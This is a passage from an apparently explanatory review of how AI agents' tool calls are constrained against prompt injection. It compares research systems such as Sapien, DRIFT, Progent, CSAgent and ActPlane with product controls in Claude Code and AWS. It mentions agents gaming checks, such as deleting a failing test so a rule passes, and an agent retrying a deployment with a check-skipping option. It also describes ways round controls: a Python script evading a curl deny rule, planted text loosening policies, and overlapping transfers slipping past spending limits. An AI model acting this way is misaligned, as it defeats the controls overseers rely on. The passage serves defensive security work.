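The policy doesn't restrict the search terms, so the first search could belong to either branch, and the engine keeps track of both possibilities. Only the second search returned message 9, an Acme invoice, and that rules out one possibility. The engine refuses a call only when no remaining possibility permits it. It works much like Schneider's security automaton, with stored values added. Under this policy the engine would also refuse a third search, so an agent whose first search found nothing would be stuck unless the generator had put an asterisk after the search to allow repeats.

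When the user asks the agent to follow instructions on a web page, `defer` leaves part of the policy unwritten until the agent has fetched the page, and the generator then fills it in. For checks that depend on meaning, `verify_with_ai` sends a judge model only the values being checked, not the agent's whole history. The generator has instructions to use code instead wherever possible. On average, Sapien called a judge 0.6 times per task on AgentDojo and about once per task on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks across 32 applications and more than 600 tools.

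### Does the policy allow any attack?

Most security tests plant an instruction and count how often the agent carries it out. The result depends on both the policy's strength and the model's own resistance, so a weak policy can look good if the model ignores the planted text. Tiffany and colleagues instead assume that the attacker completely controls the agent. For each attacker's goal, the policy fails if it permits any sequence of calls that would achieve it.

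The researchers also assume that every judge model answers "yes" and that any hole filled from text the attacker can edit permits everything. They trust a language model only to write the initial policy and to fill holes from clean text. They count an attack as blocked if the policy forbids a tool that the attacker's goal requires, and as successful if the policy permits a known attack sequence. In the remaining cases, an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash searches for a permitted route, and if it finds none, the researchers decide the case by hand.

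The comparison is with a tool allowlist that the same model generates from the same request.

| Test | Attacks ruled out by allowlist | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

These percentages cover only particular lists of attacker goals. Toolathlon came without attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote their own, choosing goals that misuse tools the task needs. A tool allowlist is weakest against this kind of attack, which helps explain why Sapien's advantage is so much larger on Toolathlon.

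Sapien slightly reduced the number of tasks that agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy. On the full Toolathlon suite, Sapien came within 4 per cent of the unconstrained agent, and on a subset of 20 tasks, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it. Failures often came from wrong guesses about data that the generator hadn't seen. For example, one policy used the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury".

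On both benchmarks, more than four fifths of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on meaning. In most of these, the attacker changes the content of a file, message or final answer that the agent is supposed to produce. On AgentDojo, another 16 per cent exploited read-only tools, which Sapien often leaves unrestricted so that the agent can explore. One attacker's goal was to make the agent visit a particular web address. DRIFT's assumption that reading does no direct harm has the same weakness, since visiting a web page can pass information to the page's owner.

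### The gain from narrower rules

Sapien's comparison with the allowlist comes closest to isolating the effect of granularity. A model writes both policies from the user's request before the agent starts, and the worst-case method removes differences in how well agents resist attacks. Sapien rules out 7 to 11 percentage points more of the AgentDojo attacks and 32 points more on the full Toolathlon suite. Granularity isn't the only difference, though, because Sapien can fill holes during the run and has the model check its first draft, while the allowlist comes from a single model call.

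Narrower rules can also raise utility. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by e-mail. The generator left `send_email` off the allowlist because permitting it for the whole task seemed too risky, so the agent couldn't send a reply the list required. Sapien deferred the decision and then permitted an e-mail only to the list's sender. A model that can only permit or forbid a whole tool may forbid one that it could safely permit with a limit on the recipient.

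DRIFT's results show that narrower rules can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Li and colleagues tested a tool filter, in which a model picks the tools for a task and removes the others. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 7.6 per cent of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 50.4 per cent of tasks while under attack. Like the filter, DRIFT's planner works from the request alone, but it also prescribes the order of the calls and their arguments. With only the planner in place, 2.1 per cent of attacks succeeded and task completion under attack fell to 36.2 per cent.

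The models and tasks differ too much to compare DRIFT directly with Sapien, but the designs suggest why their effects on harmless work are so different. DRIFT's planner commits the agent to one minimal sequence of steps, including those that only gather information. Sapien lets branches interleave, often leaves reading unrestricted, and puts its tightest limits on recipients, amounts and other arguments that determine how much damage an action can do. Granularity, as the UCLA survey defines it, doesn't capture this difference, because two policies can both restrict single arguments and still block very different amounts of harmless work.

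### The gain from changing rules during the run

Li and colleagues switched DRIFT's components on one at a time, again with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo.

| Components in use | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Planner, validator and isolator | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
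| Isolator only | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

They call the planner's rules static and the validator's dynamic. In the UCLA scheme both are dynamic, because the planner writes a new policy for each task. The ablation therefore compares rules fixed at the start of a task with rules that can change during it. It does not test rules fixed before deployment.

Without an attack, the planner lowers utility by 20 points. The validator recovers 15 of those points but raises the attack success rate by 3 points. On tasks with one or two tool calls, the fixed plan does about as well as the flexible one, but its success rate drops sharply on tasks with three or more. This fits the idea that longer tasks give the agent more chances to need a step that wasn't in the plan.

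Some of the 15 points probably aren't due to timing. DRIFT's validator lets through every tool that only reads, and a fixed rule could do the same. Progent's set-up on AgentDojo includes such a rule for harmless read-only tools. With updates switched off, Progent's initial policy still cut successful attacks from 39.9 to 2.5 per cent, and Shi and colleagues report that it maintained utility. That test used GPT-4o as the agent, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Testing a version of DRIFT whose validator allowed no unplanned calls except reads would separate the effect of timing from the effect of allowing reads.

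When Shi and colleagues allowed updates and approved them all automatically, utility rose and successful attacks fell further, to 1.0 per cent. The policy was allowed to grow, but only 6 per cent of the updates widened it. The rest left it unchanged or narrowed it, as when the agent learned the user's Slack name. Refusing every update that widened the policy reduced successful attacks even more than approving all updates did. So narrowing the policy improves security, while widening it helps utility but weakens security somewhat.

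The initial policy accounts for 37.4 points of the 38.9-point fall in successful attacks. This shows that on AgentDojo, later updates add little security to a policy that already fits the task. Sapien can also get much of the benefit of narrowing without an update, because its rule can refer to a name that a tool returned earlier. The 37.4-point fall doesn't show that writing rules for each task is what matters, because it was measured against an agent with no rules.

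The result of 1.0 per cent isn't evidence that Progent's solver works, either. With automatic approval, every proposed widening took effect, so the figure shows how rarely AgentDojo's attacks led the model to add a permission that helped the attack. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text in a tool result may lead Progent's update step to loosen the rules. The solver can catch such a change, but that gives no protection if the approver accepts every change.

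Only CSAgent's evaluation compares narrow rules prepared before deployment with narrow rules generated during use. Gong and colleagues built a second system, PVAgent, that generates and checks rules before each action.

| AgentDojo, under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 47.2% | 53.8% |
| Rules generated during the run (PVAgent) | 4.8% | 33.2% |
| Rules prepared in advance (CSAgent) | 2.0% | 35.5% |

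The rules written in advance did slightly better on both measures, although the argument for task-specific policies predicts the opposite. Gong and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to the stronger model they could use in advance and to the chance to improve its rules. The comparison therefore varied both when the rules were written and how capable the model writing them was. PVAgent is also their own approximation of the task-specific approach, not Conseca or Progent itself. Still, the experiment shows that a fixed policy with branches for different purposes can compete with one generated at the time of the task.

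The effect of timing is even harder to isolate in comparisons between whole systems. DRIFT's completion rate on AgentDojo was 18.9 percentage points higher than that of CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads anything. Li and colleagues credit DRIFT's dynamic policy, but CaMeL also uses its own interpreter to track data, and DRIFT has an isolator that cuts successful attacks to 9 per cent even without rules on tool calls. Open-ended tasks seem to have the most need for rules that change during the run, but on AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, CaMeL completed none and the other defences, including DRIFT, also did poorly.

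### How much generated policies vary

If a language model writes a policy for each task, the same request may produce different rules each time. Gong and colleagues had a model generate policies for the same functions several times, with its randomness setting at zero. The policies' average similarity was 0.76. They were much more similar in structure (0.91) than in meaning (0.60). Similarity was lowest for the travel tools (0.68) and highest for the office tools (0.83).

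These scores don't translate directly into risk, because differently worded rules may permit exactly the same calls, and changing a single character may greatly change which calls a rule permits. It is more useful to check whether A(P) and A(P′) are the same set, which a solver can do for rules as simple as Progent's by testing whether each set contains the other. Gong and colleagues also measured policies for functions, not for individual requests, so the variation in a system such as Sapien could be larger or smaller. A language model generates CSAgent's rules too. Preparing them in advance gives every user the same version, but it doesn't make the model more consistent.

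With Progent, fewer than 5 per cent of attacks succeeded whichever model wrote the policy, and only 1 per cent did with the best model. *ActGov* (2026), which uses sample tasks to generate and refine policies, found that fewer than 0.7 per cent of attacks on AgentDyn succeeded with any generator, but that utility varied widely. With the best generator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent completed 53.3 per cent of tasks when it was not under attack, while two other models wrote more restrictive policies. In an unfamiliar domain, the policies became so restrictive that no attack succeeded. A low attack rate is therefore weak evidence that a policy is well written unless the agent can also still complete its tasks.

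In Sapien's worst-case results, the choice of generator matters more for security when the tasks are harder. The method assumes that every agent is already hijacked, so the differences between models come from the policies they wrote. The best and worst generators are only 2 points apart on AgentDojo but 22.5 points apart on the Toolathlon subset, with Claude Opus 5 at 85.0 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 at 62.5. That subset has only 40 attacks, so the gap amounts to nine of them, but it is still large for systems that differ only in their policies.

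### Delay and review

Writing a detailed policy takes time. On the full Toolathlon suite, a task took 679 seconds on average with Sapien, 577 with an allowlist and 548 with no policy. Generating the policy took 148 of Sapien's 679 seconds, although the agent then needed fewer steps in most cases. On AgentDojo's short tasks, generation took about two thirds of the total time. Checking a call with ordinary code took less than a millisecond.

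Refusals also slow agents down, and how well agents recover depends on the task. On Toolathlon, agents got past 84 per cent of blocked calls within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refusals led to a permitted call, because most blocked the one action that the task required, such as changing a payment.

CSAgent doesn't generate rules during the run and needs only one extra model call per task. It added 48 per cent to the running time on AgentDojo, compared with 104 per cent for PVAgent. On two other benchmarks, CSAgent added less than 5 per cent. DRIFT and Progent each used about three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as an undefended agent.

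The effort of human review is harder to measure. Shi and colleagues cut successful attacks to zero by having a person approve policies, and they describe the burden as low because only 6 per cent of updates needed approval. But the person also reviewed the initial policy for every task. Someone who uses an agent thirty times a day would have to read thirty initial policies, plus any updates that needed approval. *Environment Steering* (2026) reduced this work by correcting the policies for ten tasks by hand and giving the model some of them as examples. The researchers still checked the generated policies, and they concede that these may be too strict or too loose.

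Tiffany and colleagues suggest that today's models can protect many kinds of task without people writing or auditing the policies. But an audit might still catch some of the failures they report. On Toolathlon, 16 per cent of successful attacks worked because the generator had written a looser rule than it could have in Sapien's language, often restricting file changes to a folder instead of a single file. In one AgentDojo policy, the generator misspelled the name of an argument, so the real argument could take any value. Checking the policy against the tool's documentation would have caught this error.

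With CSAgent, a single review covers all users. After one round of revision, its rules stopped every attack in two of the three test sets, although those same tests had exposed the gaps in the rules. Gong and colleagues also offer a proof that no unsafe action can run, but they define a conditionally permitted action as safe whenever it satisfies its policy, so the proof can't reveal a faulty policy. A faulty shared rule also affects every user until someone corrects it. For Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues propose storing policy templates and reusing them for similar tasks, which falls between shared rules and rules made for each task. They suggest this to save time, but it would also give reviewers a stable set of rules to check.

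## Studies of who can write rules, and in what form

The end users in the UCLA survey mostly write their rules in prose, which only a language model can apply. Wang and colleagues say this is because ordinary users can't write in a formal policy language. If they are right, people who can program should prefer more formal rules, and a good tool for translating prose into formal rules should give everyone else the same protection. Studies of people who write rules provide some evidence on both points.

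### Programmers also write prose

Many software projects keep a file of instructions for programming agents. *ActPlane* includes a study of these files in 64 popular projects. Language models divided the files into 2,116 statements and labelled them, and people checked a sample of 100. About 64 per cent of the statements were rules, meaning that they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest described the project.

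Programmers run these projects, but the rules are in prose. Of the rules, 45 per cent concern events that an operating system can observe, such as running a command, and 38 per cent concern the contents of files. Only 17 per cent depend purely on meaning, such as a rule that the agent must explain its reasoning. So software could check most of the rules, and a lack of programming skill can't be the only reason that nobody wrote them in code.

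A better explanation is that prose lets an author leave things out. Of the 1,127 rules that software could check, only 26 per cent name every command and file they refer to. Another 64 per cent rely on facts about the project. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't specify which command runs the tests. The remaining 9 per cent depend on the current task, such as a rule that applies "unless explicitly requested". The agent can usually fill these gaps by reading the project. A programmer writing the same rules formally would have to look up every detail and update it whenever the project changed.

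The study shows that people with the skill to write formal rules often choose prose. It doesn't show that skill is irrelevant, because it has no comparison group of people who can't program. The sample also favours projects that build AI agents, and agents increasingly maintain these files themselves.

### Deciding case by case

People can also express a policy by deciding individual cases instead of writing rules. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people recruited online to train an imaginary personal assistant. In each scenario, covering areas such as health, finance and entertainment, participants decided which of their data the assistant could share. The researchers warned them that some tools might be malicious or collect more data than necessary.

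Participants often granted too much access or too little, but their choices were fairly consistent within similar situations and often resembled those of other participants. Wu and colleagues used these patterns to build a model that predicts a person's next decision. It combines a language model, which is given the person's earlier decisions, with collaborative filtering, which predicts someone's choices from those of similar people.

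The model predicted 85.1 per cent of decisions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent when it answered only if its confidence was high. Its accuracy was 66.9 per cent with no record of a person's earlier decisions, and adding decisions from one to four earlier requests improved that by 10.8 per cent.

The accuracy figure treats all mistakes alike, but wrongly sharing a credit card number is usually worse than wrongly withholding it. The researchers also report a precision of 92.8 per cent and a recall of 85.2 per cent. Precision is the share of the model's "positive" answers that were right, and recall is the share of truly positive cases that it found. If both figures describe the same one of the two answers, they determine how many mistakes of each kind the model makes. Out of 1,000 decisions, about 696 are truly positive. The model gets 103 of these wrong, and it gives a positive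 answer in 46 cases where it shouldn't. What this means for the user depends on which answer counts as positive:

| Per 1,000 decisions | If "allow" is the positive answer | If "deny" is the positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly allowed | 46 | 103 |
| Wrongly denied | 103 | 46 |
| Total cost, if a wrong "allow" is 20 times as bad as a wrong "deny" | 1,023 | 2,106 |

One assistant could therefore do twice as much harm as another with the same accuracy. By the same arithmetic, a program that always gave the more common answer would be right about 70 per cent of the time, so the model is of little use to a new user until it has seen some decisions.

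Accuracy in this study means agreement with participants' choices, so a model scored a point even when it copied a participant's mistake of allowing too much access. The study covers only access to data, not actions such as making a payment or deleting a file.

The UCLA survey's list of representations omits one form of policy, a record of past decisions. Such a record requires very little of its author, but nobody can tell from reading it what it will permit next.

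### Describing a preference

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, compared what people write about privacy with what they choose, using smartphone apps rather than agents. Each participant wrote a short privacy statement, which could be a general attitude or a concrete rule such as sharing location only for navigation, and then decided whether particular apps could use their camera, contacts, location and so on. The researchers collected 307 statements and 14,682 decisions, or about 48 per statement.

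A language model then made the same decisions, first without the statements and then with them. Without them, it matched the majority's choice in up to 86 per cent of the tasks, but its agreement with individuals was as low as 27 per cent. Adding a person's own statement improved agreement overall, though it reached 100 per cent for some people and fell for others. The benefit seemed to depend on how good the statement was and whether its author's decisions were consistent with it.

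Groschupp and colleagues also showed participants some of the model's decisions and the reasons it gave. Where their own decisions had differed from the model's, participants preferred the model's choice 49 per cent of the time. This suggests that many of their first decisions were careless, although some people may have deferred to a confidently worded explanation. In tasks with a clear right answer, such as refusing a request unrelated to the app's purpose, the model often chose more safely than the user did. Strictly following what users say could make the results less safe, because users tend to allow too much.

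A perfect translator would therefore reproduce rules that their authors don't follow and might reject on reflection, a problem unrelated to programming. The problem is probably worse for agents than the study suggests, because most people understand what giving an app camera access means, while an agent's possible actions are much harder to foresee. The researchers also assumed that no app would try to trick the model with planted text.

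### Rules written by a language model

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested whether OpenAI's o1, a language model that is now old, could write rules in their policy language, AgentSpec. For the household robot, the researchers summarised ten safety guidelines by hand, such as not putting objects on a stove if they can't be heated. The model turned these into ten rules, with 25 dangerous scenarios as examples. The AgentSpec paper reports 95.56 per cent precision and 70.96 per cent recall.

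The paper's labels for precision and recall are almost certainly swapped. Recall is the share of dangerous scenarios that the rules catch, so a recall of 70.96 per cent would mean that the rules miss 29 in every 100. But the paper also describes 95.56 per cent as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, and the arithmetic supports this description. Of the 250 dangerous scenarios, 225 were left for testing after the 25 examples, and 215 out of 225 is 95.56 per cent. No whole number of scenarios out of 225 or 250 gives 70.96 per cent. However, if the rules also blocked 88 safe tasks, then 215 of their 303 interventions were justified, which is a precision of 70.96 per cent.

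| Out of 100 | Labels as printed | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous scenarios that the rules miss | 29 | 4 |
| Interventions that block a safe task | 4 | 29 |

The mix-up matters because Wang and colleagues, in the UCLA survey, conclude from the printed recall that automatic generation misses nearly 30 per cent of the necessary constraints. That conclusion doesn't follow under either reading, because both percentages are shares of scenarios, not of rules. Each of the ten guidelines got a rule, and the question is how well the rules fit.

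Many of the mistakes came from rules that were too broad or too narrow. One guideline vaguely prohibited pouring liquids in a way that leads to unsafe results. The model's rule banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. Another rule didn't prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. In a separate test on risky programs, the generated rules caught 87 per cent of new cases. Some failed because they followed the examples too closely, such as a rule that protected the configuration files listed in the prompt but not similar ones.

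The model also wrote rules for the self-driving system, this time from traffic laws and without examples. These rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the hand-written rules had prevented them in all eight. For a law on driving in fog or rain, the model limited speed only in the fast lane. To prevent collisions, it made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres, while the hand-written rule adjusted the following distance.

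Newer models can largely be relied on to write valid rules. *ActPlane* reports that an agent running on GPT-5.5 translated all 607 rules that an operating system could enforce, and only two needed a second attempt. Each translation cost about 3 cents, compared with an estimated 11 dollars for a software engineer's time. But a valid rule can still be a wrong translation. In the comparison of enforcement systems described earlier, ActPlane wrongly disturbed 18 compliant sequences, 17 of them because a translated rule was too broad.

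Language models have removed much of the need to know a formal language in order to write rules. The harder task now is noticing when the model has translated a rule incorrectly, and someone who couldn't have written the formal rule may not be able to check it by reading it.

### Rules taken from code or behaviour

Some systems work out a policy without asking anyone what it should be. AgentBound infers a tool's permissions from its source code with 80.9 per cent accuracy. If it omits a permission the tool needs, the error soon becomes obvious because the tool stops working, but a permission it grants unnecessarily may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

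Even a perfect inference would only describe what the code does. If a weather tool secretly uploads the user's files, an accurate list of the access its code needs would include files and the network, and someone would still have to ask why a weather tool needs them.

AgentGuardian learns its rules from records of an agent's behaviour. Researchers usually judge such systems by two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of illegitimate actions that the system permits, and the false rejection rate is the share of legitimate actions that it blocks. Systems that learn from behaviour tend to block rare but legitimate actions, such as sending a yearly report.

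Bad behaviour in the records is a more serious problem. Suppose an office assistant sends the customer list to a former contractor every Friday because nobody has updated its instructions. A system that learns from those records will treat the e-mail as normal and permit it. The system's measured error rate may not reveal this, because if the researchers take their examples of legitimate actions from the same records, they will count permitting the leak as correct and blocking it as an error.

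An attacker who can influence the agent while the system is learning can also get a harmful action into the policy. Recording the agent in a controlled test environment makes this less likely, but exposes the agent to fewer of the situations it meets in real use. Either way, someone who knows what the agent should be doing has to review the records or the resulting rules.

### Two errors in translation

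When a prose rule is translated into a formal one, the formal rule may differ from the prose, or the prose may differ from what its author wanted. The robot that couldn't water plants is mostly an example of the first problem, although the vague guideline contributed. The smartphone users whose statements didn't match their choices are an example of the second.

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, may seem to solve the problem. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a system that generates a check and verifies it before an agent uses it:

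1. A person describes a security rule in prose. One language model component writes a function that checks the agent's actions, and another writes the constraints that the function must satisfy.
2. A validator looks for ambiguities and asks the person about them. If nobody is available to answer, the system picks the most plausible interpretation itself.
3. The system generates tests and revises the function until it passes or reaches a limit on the number of attempts.
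4. A program verifier tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints. If it can't, it returns an error or a counterexample, and the system tries again.

The proof has the form {C_pre} p {C_post}. If the constraints C_pre hold before the function p runs, the constraints C_post hold when it finishes. The formula uses these constraints in place of the person's prose, and a language model wrote them too.

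The office rule shows what this means in practice. Suppose an employee writes it in prose and the model turns it into a constraint: whenever the function permits an e-mail, every address in the `to` field is either inside the company or named by the user. Three different mistakes could remain:

| Mistake | Where the mismatch is | Does the verifier catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The function checks only the first address in `to` | between the function and the constraint | yes, with an outsider as the second address |
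| The function and the constraint both ignore the `cc` field | between the formal rule and the prose | no |
| The employee also wanted to stop the assistant from sharing files with outsiders by link | between the prose and the employee's intention | no |

Verification can catch only the first error, and it catches every instance only if the constraints express the prose correctly. In the second row, the formal rule differs from the prose, but the proof succeeds because the function and the constraint contain the same mistake. Having a different person or model write the constraints would make shared mistakes less likely. No proof can find the mistake in the third row, because the employee never wrote down the missing part of the rule.

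The validator in the second step is more likely to reveal the gap, because it can ask the employee a question such as "Should this also apply to shared links?" Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which asking users for clarification improved agents' success by up to 74 per cent, although those questions were about tasks, not security rules. If the system answers its own questions, it may choose the wrong interpretation and then prove that the function implements it.

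The guarantee also doesn't cover the function's inputs. In Miculicich and colleagues' system, a language model extracts these inputs from the agent's data while the agent runs. If the model mistakenly adds an outsider to the list of people the user has named, the verified function will permit the e-mail.

Users who can't read a formal rule could still check it by looking at what it permits and blocks. A system might show the employee four or five e-mails the rule would permit and a few it would block, including one with an outsider in `cc` and one with a shared link. These examples can reveal both errors if they are well chosen. The smartphone study gives some reason to think this would help, since many participants changed their minds after reviewing a particular decision.

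### The case against agents as authors

The strongest objection to letting language models write rules is that a hijacked agent could rewrite its own limits, a risk called the authorship hazard. Lee and Lee therefore let agents draft rules but not approve them. They define a rule's author as whoever makes it binding, regardless of who writes the text.

Each approval works only once and only for the exact text submitted. Since the agent can't create an approval, nothing it does by itself can change the published rules. The argument also requires that an agent can't negotiate better terms than the provider has published. Lee and Lee tested this in 12 negotiations using real data-exchange software. When the requesting side asked for wider permissions, the provider's software still issued an agreement with the published terms.

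They stress that this is the easier half of the problem, because an agent can still influence what a person approves. Of the 90 edits in their experiment, 75 would have changed what the agreement permitted or required if published. They constructed these edits deliberately, so the figure shows what an agent could do with a single change, not how often agents would do it.

An automatic filter is supposed to send dangerous edits to two human reviewers, but its conditions can be read narrowly or broadly. For example, a condition could cover only the deletion of a prohibition, or any weakening of it. Under the narrow reading, 33 of the 69 edits to the policy's text that had a real effect got through without extra review. Under the broad reading, none did, but the filter also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect.

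Review takes a lot of work. Lee and Lee assume that one approver can handle 20 drafts per period. If each organisation submits a draft every five periods, an approver can serve 100 organisations when every draft needs careful review, and 138 when about 72 per cent do. If each submits a draft every period, those numbers fall to 20 and 28. Nobody has measured whether reviewers would notice a harmful draft, which is a serious gap because the whole design depends on their judgement.

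Research on translation has the same gap. Lee and Lee examined four systems in which language models write data-sharing policies or related documents. All four had been tested for the quality of their output, and one scored nearly 92 per cent. None had a step in which a person or a rule decides whether the output may take effect.

### Agents that can only add limits

*ActPlane*, by contrast, argues that the agent is well placed to write the concrete rules, as long as it can't weaken anything a higher authority has decided. Most of the rules in its study leave out details that depend on the project or the task. The agent is already reading the project, while a distant administrator may not know which command runs the tests.

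ActPlane assigns each group of processes to a domain, and the rules of a domain D are:

policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)

In ActPlane, an agent can add only to the local rules, and the rules it adds apply only to its own domain and the domains below it. ActPlane's rules either restrict actions or give notices, so adding rules never permits more actions.

This answers much of Lee and Lee's objection, which is mainly about agents that widen their own permissions. But an agent can also get around a rule without changing it. For example, an inherited rule might forbid committing code without a label showing that somebody has approved it. An agent that could create the label itself could commit code without approval. ActPlane's kernel checker rejects additions that would let an agent do this. It does not stop an agent from satisfying a rule that the tests must pass by deleting a failing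 test and running the rest. Deleting the test changes the rule's effect without changing its wording, as reclassifying data fields did in Lee and Lee's experiment.

Extra limits can also do harm. A hijacked agent could forbid itself from sending any messages, including the one that would have alerted its owner. An organisation that needs the agent to report problems can't rely on prohibitions alone.

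Whether an agent can safely add rules also depends on the form of the rules. If every rule is a prohibition, each new one can only narrow what the agent may do. Progent's rules can also permit actions, so it needs a solver to determine whether a change narrows or widens the policy. This can be even harder to determine in the data-sharing agreements that Lee and Lee study, where a duty might require the agent to anonymise all fields in class F2. Moving a field from F2 to a stricter class, F3, would remove it from that duty, even though the move looks like a tightening. Their filter therefore sends every reclassification to reviewers. In an earlier test, it flagged all 30 harmless drafts that tightened a field's class.

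ActPlane also allows a language model to write the rules that the agent can't change, as long as they are in place before the agent starts. In a test on 361 workplace tasks that call for an unsafe step, such as leaking credentials or deleting system settings, GPT-5.5 wrote the rules after reading only the task description. The agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks without the rules, and in 28 of those 106 with them. The rules were also triggered in 16 per cent of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without them. In 58 tasks, the model found nothing specific to forbid and wrote no rules.

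These tasks suit the method because their descriptions often name the files or commands involved. The author of the rules would have no such clue about an instruction hidden in a document the agent opens later.

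## What deployed products do

Several products let one person choose between kinds of enforcement, sometimes within a single settings file. The makers' documentation describes the available options but not which ones customers turn on, although Anthropic has published some figures on how people use Claude Code.

### Claude Code

Claude Code has a file of prose instructions and a separate list of permission rules. According to Anthropic, the harness enforces the permission rules, whatever the model decides. The instruction file influences what the model tries to do but doesn't change what the harness allows.

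A sample settings file from Anthropic contains rules like these:

```
"allow": [ "Bash(npm run lint)", "Bash(npm run test *)" ],
"deny":  [ "Bash(curl *)", "Read(./.env)" ]
```

`Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands. The agent may run the project's own checks without asking, but it may not use the download program `curl` or read the file `.env`, where programmers often keep passwords. An "ask" rule makes the harness get the user's confirmation first. Writing such a list takes no programming, but like other checks on tool calls, its patterns can miss a different way of doing the same thing. For example, a Python script can download the same page as `curl` without matching `curl *`.

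Users can change these rules while the agent is working. In Anthropic's current version, a change takes effect from the agent's next tool call. The owner of a permission list can therefore leave it fixed, set it for a session or change it during the run.

Developers can also write hooks, which are programs that inspect a call before the permission rules apply. The sandbox works at a lower level and limits what an action can reach once it runs. Anthropic distinguishes it from permission modes, which determine whether the agent asks before acting. A sandbox without network access would stop the Python script that got past the `curl` rule.

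In Anthropic's "auto mode", a classifier handles most of the approvals that users used to give by hand. Read-only tools and anything the user has already allowed go ahead without it, and most other calls are sent to it. The classifier acts as a judge model, blocking actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In one of Anthropic's examples, a deployment command failed a safety check, the agent tried again with an option that skips the check, and the classifier blocked the second attempt.

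Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how an organisation can tell the classifier which code repositories, storage areas and internet domains to trust, and how to override the default rules. If the agent keeps proposing blocked actions, the harness eventually asks the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intention is unclear, and it recommends running the agent in an isolated environment even with auto mode on.

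### Four other programming agents

Wang and colleagues found a similar mixture in competing products as of April 2026. OpenAI's Codex had a rules file that ordinary software applied, and its sandbox settings ranged from write access to one workspace to full access to the machine. GitHub's Copilot CLI let users allow or deny tools with flags such as `--allow-tool` when they started a session. Google's Gemini CLI read a configuration file of rules that could test individual arguments.

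In Cursor, how a rule is enforced can depend on who writes it. Users write prose in a rules file and rely on the model to comply, while administrators set a policy that the platform enforces. These products change quickly, so some details may be out of date.

### Amazon translates prose into formal rules

Amazon Web Services sells a service that checks agents' tool calls at a gateway outside the agent. Amazon's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an engine that checks each call against rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language, before the tool runs. Users can write the rules directly in Cedar or start from English.

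In AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, the example is a rule that lets a user called "refund-agent" process refunds of less than 500 dollars. The translation, simplified here, is:

```
permit process_refund
when username == "refund-agent" and amount < 500
```

Getting from the sentence to a binding rule takes four steps:

1. A person describes the rule in English.
2. A language model drafts one or more Cedar policies, using the gateway's descriptions of its tools.
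3. The service checks that the drafts fit those tools. It also uses automated reasoning to look for rules that permit too much, permit too little or contain a condition that can never be true.
4. A person reviews the drafts and creates a policy from one of them. According to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, the service deletes drafts after seven days.

The language model therefore writes the formal text but doesn't make it binding, as Lee and Lee recommend. Checking drafts against the tools' descriptions should also catch mistakes such as the misspelled argument name that left a gap in one of Sapien's policies.

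But these checks can't establish what the author meant. The refund rule permits any number of refunds of 499 dollars each. It is valid Cedar, it fits the tool, and its conditions can be true, so a reviewer has to notice that it doesn't limit the total amount refunded.

Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. In Dogwood, AWS's newer policy language, the interpreter looks up the relevant history before each decision and adds the result to the data that Cedar evaluates (InfoQ, 2026). The lookup can check whether an event happened within a period, count events or distinct values, or sum values. A component other than Cedar therefore stores the history, as in the arrangement described in the theory section.

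AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a share sale that needs prior approval. In simplified form:

```
permit sell_shares
when within the past hour:
     ApproveSale returned approved = true
     for the same stock and number of shares
```

The history covers only one session, so the spending counted against a limit written this way resets to zero when a new session begins. Anyone who wants a daily limit has to consider who can open sessions.

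Stateful rules can also fail when calls overlap. InfoQ retells AWS's example of three transfers of 2,000 dollars that all arrive before any of them has finished. Suppose that the limit is 5,000 dollars. A rule can add up the transfers that have been completed or the transfers that the agent has requested:

| Transfer | Total if the rule counts completed transfers | Verdict | Total if the rule counts requests | Verdict |
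|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | permit | $2,000 | permit |
| 2 | $2,000 | permit | $4,000 | permit |
| 3 | $2,000 | permit | $6,000 | refuse |

Each total includes the transfer being checked. Counting completed transfers lets 6,000 dollars through, even though the rule looks correct and the engine applies it as written. Counting requests prevents this, but a transfer that later fails may still use up part of the limit. Someone who writes "no more than 5,000 dollars in total" in English is unlikely to think about which of the two to count. This matters because AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* extends the translation service from Cedar to rules of this kind.

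### Google has a model judge the prose

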